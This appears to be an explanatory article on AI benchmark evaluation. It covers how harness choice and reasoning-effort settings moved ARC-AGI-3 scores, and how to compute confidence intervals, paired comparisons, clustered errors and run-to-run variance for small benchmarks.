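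ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations, which for Astra are compaction and keeping the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The table gives the scores and costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the difference between the harnesses added.

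| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost | Difference in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
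| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |

In the Standard harness, Astra's score rises steadily from low to max effort, but it scored twice as high with no reasoning as it did at low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. At low effort, the model may have shifted some of its thinking from its visible notes, which the harness keeps, to hidden reasoning, which the harness discards.

Higher effort didn't make the runs more expensive. In the Provider Adapter harness, cost fell with each increase in effort, and the run at "max" cost 26% less than the run at "none". In the Standard harness, cost rose and fell between settings, but "none" was still the most expensive and "max" the cheapest by a wide margin. A model that plans better may finish a game in fewer actions, and so make fewer paid requests. A model that gets stuck early can also cost less, because ARC Prize stops it once it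 has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level. That may be why "low" cost less than "none" or "medium" in the Standard harness.

At equal effort, the Provider Adapter harness raised the score by 36 to 81 points and cut the cost by 34% to 60% compared with the other harness. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness than at max effort in the other. The choice of harness mattered far more than the effort setting, since scores across the six effort levels differed by only 3.2 points in the Provider Adapter harness. However, those scores were all close to 100%, which left little room for effort to make a difference, so effort could still matter on harder games.

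Each score comes from the benchmark's semi-private set, which has 55 environments, so one environment is worth 1.8 points. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run and cap its cost at $10,000. Every run in the table exceeded that cap, so ARC Prize must have departed from the policy in at least that respect. The 1.3-point gap between high and max in the Provider Adapter harness is less than one environment, so with one run per setting, it could be due to chance. The gap between none and low in the Standard harness is almost ten environments and is less likely to be due to chance, but only repeated runs could confirm that.

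Small gaps like these still affect the headline score. According to The Next Web, a draft of OpenAI's launch post listed Astra's score as 98.6%, but the published post listed 99.99%. These figures closely match ARC Prize's results at the max and high settings, respectively. Picking the best of six nearly equal results makes a model look slightly better than it is, because the highest result is usually partly due to luck.

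### When more reasoning seems to hurt

A score can fall at a higher effort setting because a limit cut the reasoning off, because of chance, or because the extra reasoning led the model away from a right answer. The reasoning itself does harm only in the last case, and readers often can't distinguish that case from the other two using published scores.

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) measured how cutting reasoning off affects accuracy. They tested OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond and on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader multiple-choice test. For each question, they let the model finish reasoning at low or medium effort and noted how many tokens it used. They then stopped the same model's high-effort reasoning at that length and recorded the option it assigned the highest probability. Answers from the completed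 reasoning were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than those from the interrupted high-effort reasoning.

In a separate comparison at 512 tokens, most of the advantage of lower effort came from runs that had already finished. When both runs were still unfinished, the differences were smaller and went in both directions, so the advantage doesn't mean that high effort produced worse reasoning. High effort could reach a higher final accuracy when the researchers let it finish. The curves for two effort levels of one model can therefore cross, as the curves for two models can, and the better setting depends on the deadline.

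A prompt can have a similar effect. Carlon and colleagues asked another open model, Qwen3-14B, to reason concisely and to prioritize an early usable answer. The prompt raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 63.5% when they stopped it at 512 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was only about one point and could have been due to chance.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that models answered 3% to 19% of questions correctly at one token limit and wrongly at a larger one, depending on the model and benchmark, even when they excluded answers that had been cut off. They attribute this to overthinking, in which reasoning itself does harm, but small variations between supposedly identical runs are a more likely cause. The limit in their study only determined where the software stopped the text, so raising it from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should not have changed an answer that the model finished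 within 1,024, especially at temperature 0. Servers can produce small variations even at that temperature. The researchers also found that 86% to 94% of the affected questions were affected in only one of the four models. They take this as a sign that overthinking is specific to each model, but random changes would produce much the same pattern.

An average score can hide losses on individual tasks. ARC Prize lists Claude Opus 5's results on 120 public puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the series. At max effort, the model solved eight puzzles that it failed at high effort, but failed three that it solved at high effort, for a net gain of five. The three losses could be due to chance.

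An attempt that reaches the right answer and later gives a wrong one is better evidence of harm. McFadyen and colleagues often saw this on HealthBench. To show that an effort setting causes harm, an evaluator would need to run each task many times at both settings, without a limit that cuts attempts off at either one.

### Equal tokens, equal money or equal time

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that comparing models at their maximum effort can hide how much they have improved. In his June 2026 example, the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 looked small when both ran at maximum effort and large when both used the same number of tokens.

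For example, suppose an older and a newer model both gain 10 points from each tenfold increase in tokens, and the newer one needs only a quarter as many tokens to reach any given score. At equal tokens, the newer model leads by 10 × log₁₀ 4, or about 6 points. But if the older model uses four times as many tokens as the newer one when both run at their maximum settings, they get the same score. Any gap also narrows near the top of a benchmark, because neither model can exceed 100%.

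OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the model scored higher than GPT-5.4 on three coding benchmarks while using fewer tokens, which fits this account. McFadyen and colleagues compared the output tokens that models needed for tasks they solved in at least two attempts. Newer models needed fewer on four of six benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but not clearly fewer on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

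As a remedy, Brown proposes publishing curves of performance against compute. In his talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, he argued that single scores also obscure trends that matter for safety. McFadyen and colleagues likewise recommend comparing generations of models across a wide range of matched budgets. A comparison at maximum effort shows the best each model can do, but it doesn't reliably show which model does more with a given amount of compute.

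Matching compute requires a common unit, and no available unit is neutral. Tokens are closest to the work a model does, and they don't depend on prices. But developers divide text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph may count as more tokens for one model than another. A token from a large model also takes more computation than one from a small model. Token totals for agents can be misleading too, because a model that takes many short turns may reread the same text repeatedly.

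Measuring compute in dollars allows comparisons between very different systems, and cost is what most users care about. ARC Prize calculates costs from public retail prices, which include the developer's profit margin and can change suddenly while the model stays the same. The choice between tokens and dollars can decide which model looks more efficient. The Next Web reports that on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scored 61, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each token from Astra cost 2.5 times as much, but at maximum effort each task cost only 75% more. If both models used a similar mix of input and output, Astra needed about 30% fewer tokens (1.75/2.5 = 0.7), which makes it more efficient than Sol by tokens but less efficient by dollars.

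Models can also be compared with people on cost. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra's cheapest run cost around $315 per game.

Elapsed time matters most to someone waiting for an answer. It depends on the model, but also on the hardware, how busy the servers are and how much work runs in parallel, so another evaluator may not be able to reproduce it. Differences in elapsed time can also be larger or smaller than differences in token use. ARC Prize compared Astra's two harnesses on 167 combinations of game and effort level that both had solved. The Provider Adapter harness used 49% fewer tokens and finished 3.66 times as fast.

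The amount a model used is more informative than the limit it was given, whichever unit an evaluator chooses. Two models may have the same limit of a million tokens while one typically stops after 100,000. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows such differences by plotting scores against actual cost and connecting each model's effort levels with a line. For Astra in the Provider Adapter harness, this line would move toward lower cost as effort increased.

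### How far a harness can move a score

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath's problems, but when Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025, it solved only about 10%. Epoch, which had no part in OpenAI's tests, suggested that the harness, the compute or the selection of problems might have differed. Epoch was then using a limit of 100,000 tokens, which it raised in November 2025 because models were increasingly reaching it. So many conditions differed that nobody can work out from the two scores how much each contributed to the gap.

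Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. Those differences amount to as many as 55 and 75 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Epoch considers the harness the most important choice in setting up such a benchmark, particularly for weaker models.

The programming interface (API) that the harness uses to call the model can also affect benchmark scores. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own API and the common OpenAI-style one on tau-bench, which simulates customer service.

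A new harness can change scores a lot without changing which model ranks higher. If it adds ten points to both models' scores, the gap between them stays the same. But if it adds ten points only to a model that was five points behind, that model moves five points ahead. Evaluators therefore have to run both models in each harness to learn whether the ranking holds, because testing only one can't show how the gap changes.

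### A shared harness or the developer's own

The main argument for a shared harness is that it tests every model under the same conditions and keeps human ingenuity from affecting the score. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it didn't allow special harnesses on its official leaderboard. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper supports this rule with an experiment in which researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tested them on the full public set. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with and without it. The harness evidently supplied a strategy that worked for some games and didn't help with others.

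A purpose-built harness can raise a model's score. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13% in the official one. But the researchers also used a higher effort setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result, so the 95% reflects these reruns as well as the harness.

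OpenAI objected that the official harness put its models at a disadvantage. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and summarise long conversations, and its products do the same. With both features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

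Testing models under identical conditions is not always fair. A harness that drops hidden reasoning does more harm to a model that depends on it than to one that writes everything into visible notes. But letting each developer choose the conditions for its own model makes the comparison unequal.

The two settings clearly helped Sol, but OpenAI's result doesn't show that it overtook Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the 25 public games and Opus 5's from the 55 semi-private ones. The two sets aren't equally hard, and ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which is harder. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the public set was probably easier for Sol.

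François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every user of a developer's API, The Decoder reports. He acknowledged that this could leave developers on unequal terms, but considered it acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported." ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them separately.

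Labeling results by harness helps only if people don't compare results across harnesses. When Astra came out, many reports, including The Next Web's, compared its 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, still a very large improvement over Sol.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can also reverse a ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives December scores for newer models. In the Standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%. With a provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. Comparing Gemini's adapter score with Claude's Standard score would put Gemini 16 points ahead, although it trails Claude by 31 points when both use the Standard harness.

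## How precise is a score based on a small set of tasks?

Even if two models use the same harness and budget, their scores depend on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. A model that solves 27 of 30 problems might solve anywhere from about 74% to 97% of a much larger set of similar problems. Small benchmarks can reveal large differences between models but usually can't confirm a lead of a few points.

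### Tasks as a sample

To calculate this uncertainty, statisticians treat a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger population of similar tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, writes a model's score on task i as

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the model's solve rate on the task and εᵢ is the luck of one attempt. The evaluator wants to know μ, the average solve rate over the whole population, but sees only n tasks. The measured average can miss μ because these tasks suit the model unusually well or badly, or because the attempts happened to go well or badly.

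A benchmark score can describe performance on a fixed list of tasks, or it can be used to estimate performance on similar tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The choice of tasks creates uncertainty only about generalized accuracy. Suppose a model's solve rates on 30 tasks range evenly from 0 to 100%. An evaluator who measured every rate exactly would know the benchmark accuracy exactly, but their estimate of generalized accuracy would still typically be off by about 5 points.

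A company with 50 particular documents to translate needs only a model's score on those 50, but most people who read a mathematics score want to know how the model would do on other problems. This can change how two models compare. In its analysis of 22 models, NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on GPQA-Diamond in benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's own questions) but not in generalized accuracy (accuracy on similar questions in general).

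A more serious problem is that few benchmarks are random samples. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmark papers, found that only 17.1% used random sampling. A standard error accounts for chance variation in which tasks were sampled but not for bias in how the makers chose them, so the uncertainty about a model's score on other tasks is often larger than the error bars show.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

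The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the value it estimates. If each task gets one attempt and a grader marks it right or wrong, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. The usual method takes the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a model that solves 77% of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23/198), or 3.0 points, so the interval extends about 6 points either way. Epoch AI measured a score of 84.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on this benchmark, with a standard error of 2.6 points. Google reported 86.4%, which is less than one standard error away, so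 the two results are compatible.

Published error bars often show one standard error rather than a 95% interval. The computer scientist Ian Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that such a bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time. He found that most companies that publish error bars don't clearly label them. Doubling the width of a one-standard-error bar gives roughly a 95% interval, which is a better basis for comparing models by eye.

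Even with correct intervals, overlap is a poor test of whether two models differ, because the intervals can overlap slightly when the difference is significant. Researchers conventionally call a gap significant when its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good. Arawjo notes that two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, which is well below that threshold.

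### Why the usual interval fails on small benchmarks

For 27 correct answers out of 30, the standard error is 5.5 points, and the usual interval runs from 79% to 101%, which exceeds the maximum possible score. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. Thirty results may be too few for this approximation, especially when nearly all are successes.

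Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how badly the approximation fails. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), giving 80,000 simulated evaluations in total. They calculated intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

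With 100 questions, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and even less often on smaller benchmarks. One reason is that the formula calculates the standard error from the observed score. A model with a true solve rate of 95% has a 21% chance of solving all 30 tasks in a benchmark. The standard error is then zero, so the interval contains only 100% and misses the true rate of 95%.

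Bootstrap intervals also did poorly. A program calculates them by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results and measuring how much the average varies. If every observed result is a success, every new sample is also perfect, so the bootstrap interval has zero width too.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that possible rate, not from the observed score. Its limits are

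[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. The other alternative is a Bayesian interval. It starts by treating all true rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely and updates them with the results. After S successes and F failures, the updated probabilities follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval.

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
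|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 79% to 101% | 74% to 97% | 74% to 96% |
| 152 of 198 | 71% to 83% | 70% to 82% | 70% to 82% |
| 40 of 40 | 100% to 100% | 91% to 100% | 91% to 100% |

A third method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. For a score of 27 out of 30, it gives 73% to 98%.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual interval works well when a benchmark is large enough, but they argue that nobody can name a size at which it becomes safe, and that the alternatives are just as easy to calculate. In the table, the methods differ by only about half a point for a score of 77% on 198 questions, so the choice hardly matters there, but it matters a great deal on a 30-problem competition or for a score near 100%.

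With too few items, no method gives much information. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran separate simulations for evaluations with fewer than 100 items and also advises against bootstrap intervals. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### Scores near 100%

A perfect score on a small benchmark is compatible with a substantial failure rate. If a model fails a share f of all similar tasks, its chance of solving n of them in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce a perfect result at least 5% of the time is therefore

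f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 40 tasks this is 7.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives nearly the same answer, 7.5%. The limit in the table above is higher, at about 9%, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

Adding tasks only slowly narrows the range of uncertainty around a score. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of text-formatting errors, gives the example of 180 hits in 180 cases, where the Wilson interval still extends down to 97.9%.

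As scores approach 100%, the standard error shrinks in percentage points but grows relative to the failure rate. A model that misses 8 of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions scores 96.0%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 92.2% to 97.9%, so its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. A user who has to find and repair the failures would face almost four times as many at the top of that range as at the bottom.

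Detecting a difference between two rare failure rates takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers tests that count a model's unsafe responses. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, an evaluator would need about 4,670 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the 400 prompts in HarmBench, a widely used safety test, the chance would be less than 20%. Yet if a model had no failures on those 400 prompts, the evaluator could be fairly confident that its failure rate was below 0.75%. The same arithmetic applies to any benchmark that the leading models have nearly solved.

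### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt different tasks, the standard error of the gap between them is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). When they attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can do better with a paired comparison, which tests the differences task by task. Some tasks are hard for both models and some are easy for both, and this shared variation cancels out. Miller gives the paired standard error as

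SE_(A−B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across tasks. The more the models agree on which tasks are hard, the smaller the standard error becomes.

Suppose model A solves 40 of 50 tasks and model B solves 36. The 8-point gap has a standard error of 8.5 points if the two scores are treated as independent. If the models are instead compared task by task, the standard error depends on how often only one of them solves a task. The table shows two ways the same scores could arise.

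| | Both solve | Only A solves | Only B solves | Neither solves | Paired standard error | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 disagreements | 31 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 7.4 points | 0.42 |
| 4 disagreements | 36 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 3.8 points | 0.125 |

The p-values come from McNemar's exact test, which ignores every task on which the models had the same result. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. Fourteen tosses split 9 to 5 or more unevenly 42% of the time, and four tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁴). Neither result is good evidence that A is better.

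The normal approximation is also misleading in the case with four disagreements. The gap is slightly more than two standard errors, which would give a p-value of about 0.04 and make the lead appear significant. The exact test gives a p-value three times as large. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses the exact test whenever there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

If two models get different results on five tasks and the same model wins all five, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.0625. Six such wins give 0.031, so at least six are needed for significance. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) uses this to calculate the smallest gap the test can confirm on n tasks, which is 6/n. With one attempt per task, that is 20 points on one year's AIME, 14.6 on the 41 private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, 9.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 3.0 on GPQA-Diamond. These are best cases,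 in which every disagreement favours the same model. On a set of 48 SWE-bench tasks the minimum is 12.5 points, but in simulations with realistic patterns of disagreement, the true gap had to be 20.7 points for an 80% chance of detection.

Larger benchmarks also fail to separate many models with adjacent ranks. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 legal research questions and applied McNemar's test to each of the 12 adjacent pairs. Only two pairs differed significantly. The table shows those two and, for comparison, the pairs ranked 1–2 and 11–12.

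| Pair | Scores | Questions only one model passed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 42.9% and 40.0% | 52 to 39 | 0.173 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | 38.5% and 31.2% | 57 to 27 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 | 20.8% and 15.5% | 43 to 21 | 0.006 |
| Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.3 | 15.5% and 15.3% | 33 to 32 | 0.901 |

Drozdov and colleagues conclude that the leaderboard can sort models into tiers but can't rank them in a strict order. Neighbouring models aren't necessarily equal just because the difference between their scores isn't significant. The best estimate of the gap between the top two models is still 3 points, but these 413 questions are too few to rule out a tie.

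### Comparing scores on different tasks

Scores from different tasks can't be paired, so the difference between them is more uncertain. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the first version of Tier 4, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If this access had inflated the scores of OpenAI's models, those models should have done better on the 28, but Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of them, compared with 55% of the 20 withheld problems.

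The 30-point gap is large, but it is based on only 11 solved problems in the held-out group and 7 in the other. The Wilson intervals run from 34% to 74% for the held-out problems and from 13% to 43% for the rest. Epoch AI found the gap not statistically significant. Fisher's exact test, the standard small-sample test for two separate groups, gives a p-value of 0.07, while the normal approximation gives about 0.03. Bowyer and colleagues found Fisher's test too conservative on small samples and the normal approximation not conservative enough, so the result is best described as borderline.

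On FrontierMath's easier tiers, where OpenAI has all the problems but not all the solutions, the gap went the other way. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch holds back, but the difference was again not significant. Gaps in opposite directions are better explained by chance than by a consistent benefit from access. But there are too few held-out problems to rule out a benefit of several points.

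### Tasks that come in groups

All these formulas assume that tasks are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage or several repairs to one software project. A model that misinterprets the passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller corrects the standard error by adding a term for tasks in the same group:

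SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_(i≠j) (s_(i,c) − s̄)(s_(j,c) − s̄))

Here s_(i,c) is the score on task i in group c, and s̄ is the overall average. The added term is large when a model tends to pass or fail the tasks in a group together. Miller calculated the standard error with and without this term for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 1.34 points with the term and 0.44 without it, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. Including the term nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but increased it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

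A simpler formula is useful for planning. If every group has m tasks and the correlation between tasks in the same group is ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this formula on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many versions of each grade-school problem, made by changing the details in a template. He repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and recorded how much a small open model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten versions each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals didn't widen to match, and they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

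The correlation within templates was 0.74, so the design effect for ten versions is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7. A hundred problems made from ten templates therefore give about as much precision as 13 independent problems. Qiu measured an even greater loss of precision, partly because his 100-template sets each included much of a limited pool of templates, so they varied less than the formula assumes.

Grouping matters much less on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories. Across 129 public submissions, differences between repositories typically explained only about 3% of the variation in results. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random.

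Corrected standard errors also need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tried resampling whole repositories, which is the bootstrap version of Miller's correction. With tasks from two repositories, the 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With one repository they never did, because there was no variation between repositories to measure. Qiu then estimated ρ from earlier results on other tasks or models and widened the ordinary intervals accordingly, which brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%.

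### How many tasks a comparison needs

An evaluator can estimate in advance how many tasks a comparison requires. Miller's formula for a paired comparison is

n = (z_(α/2) + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

In this formula, δ is the true gap the evaluator wants to detect, and ω² measures how much the difference between the models' solve rates varies from task to task. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much repeated attempts at the same task vary, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts per task. The z values set the risk of error. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power), and the square of their sum is 7.85.

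In his own example, Miller assumes that ω² is 1/9 and that scores don't vary between attempts. Detecting a 3-point gap then takes 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03², or 969 tasks. He concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

Reasoning models vary between attempts, so a single-attempt comparison needs more tasks. With one attempt each, the difference between two models' scores on a task is 1, 0 or −1. Its variance is d − δ², where d is the share of tasks on which their outcomes differ and δ is the gap between their overall scores. If outcomes differ on a fifth of the tasks, detecting a 3-point gap takes 7.85 × (0.2 − 0.0009)/0.0009, or about 1,700 tasks. A fifth is realistic, since neighbouring models on Legal Research Bench had different outcomes on 12% to 27% of questions.

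| True gap | Tasks needed if outcomes differ on 10% of tasks | Tasks needed if outcomes differ on 20% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 620 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,700 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 |

None of the reasoning benchmarks with 30 to 198 tasks comes close to these numbers. Repeated attempts at each task reduce the number of tasks needed, but only up to a point. In Miller's example of a 198-question benchmark, raising the attempts per question from one to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from about 13 points to 7.5. If the tasks come in groups, the evaluator must also multiply the required number of tasks by the design effect for the differences between the models.

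### Picking the best of many results

The highest of many scores usually overstates the model's ability, because a model reaches the top of a leaderboard partly by being good and partly because the tasks happened to suit it. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose ten models each have a true score of 77% on a population of questions like GPQA-Diamond's, and each is tested on its own random set of 198. The standard error of each score is 3 points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the top model will typically score between 81% and 82%. If all ten models get the same questions, an easy set raises every score together, which reduces the top model's lead. With a correlation of 0.5 between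 the models' errors, its expected lead over the average, which is still entirely due to chance, falls from 4.6 points to 3.3.

The same luck inflates a model's score when the developer reports its best result from several effort levels or prompts. The inflation grows with the number of settings tried, and readers can't correct for it unless the developer reports that number.

Leaderboards compare many models, so the top score may be partly luck. SWE-bench Verified had results for 173 models when *SOTA or Luck?* examined it, with two tied for first place at 79.2%. The paper proposes RULER, a method that adjusts the top score for having been selected as the highest and shows how precisely the data determine each model's rank.

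Testing many pairs of models also raises the chance of a false alarm. Four models form six pairs, and each test at the 5% level can produce one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports simulations in which four equally good models produced at least one false alarm 19% of the time. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It reduced that rate to about 4%.

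Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction, and three did after it. On Legal Research Bench, the significance threshold for 12 tests would be 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over GLM-5.2 would still be significant, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Kimi K2.6 (p = 0.006) would not.

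The correction applies to claims about the whole leaderboard. A buyer who decided beforehand to compare only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 would be making a single test and could use the ordinary threshold. A developer who tries several settings can avoid an inflated score by choosing the best setting on one group of tasks and reporting its score on another, but splitting a benchmark of 30 or 40 tasks leaves few in each group.

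## How much does the same model's score vary from run to run?

On a benchmark of 500 tasks, two runs of the same model under identical settings usually differ by one or two percentage points, and occasionally by five or six. On a 30-problem competition, a gap of ten points is not unusual. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and it can't reveal a problem that affects every run, such as a machine with too little memory.

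### Variance from tasks and from attempts

The variance of a score is the square of its standard error. Miller splits it into a part from the choice of tasks and a part from the luck of each attempt:

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Here n is the number of tasks, Var(x) measures how much the model's solve rate x differs between tasks, and E[σ²] is the average variance between attempts at the same task. If a grader marks answers right or wrong, a task with solve rate x has a variance between attempts of x(1 − x). This is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails, and highest when it succeeds half the time. Averaging K attempts at each task shrinks only the second part:

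Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

In Miller's example, solve rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The variance between tasks, Var(x), is then 1/12, and the average variance between attempts at the same task, E[σ²], is 1/6, so two thirds of the total variance comes from the attempts. With K attempts per task, the total variance is (1 + 2/K)/3 of what it is with one attempt. The table applies this formula to a benchmark of 30 tasks.

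| Attempts per task | Total variance, compared with one attempt | Standard error from attempts alone | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 7.5 points | 9.1 points |
| 2 | 67% | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 50% | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| unlimited | 33% | 0 | 5.3 |

Two attempts cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. The standard error falls by a smaller proportion because it is the square root of the variance.

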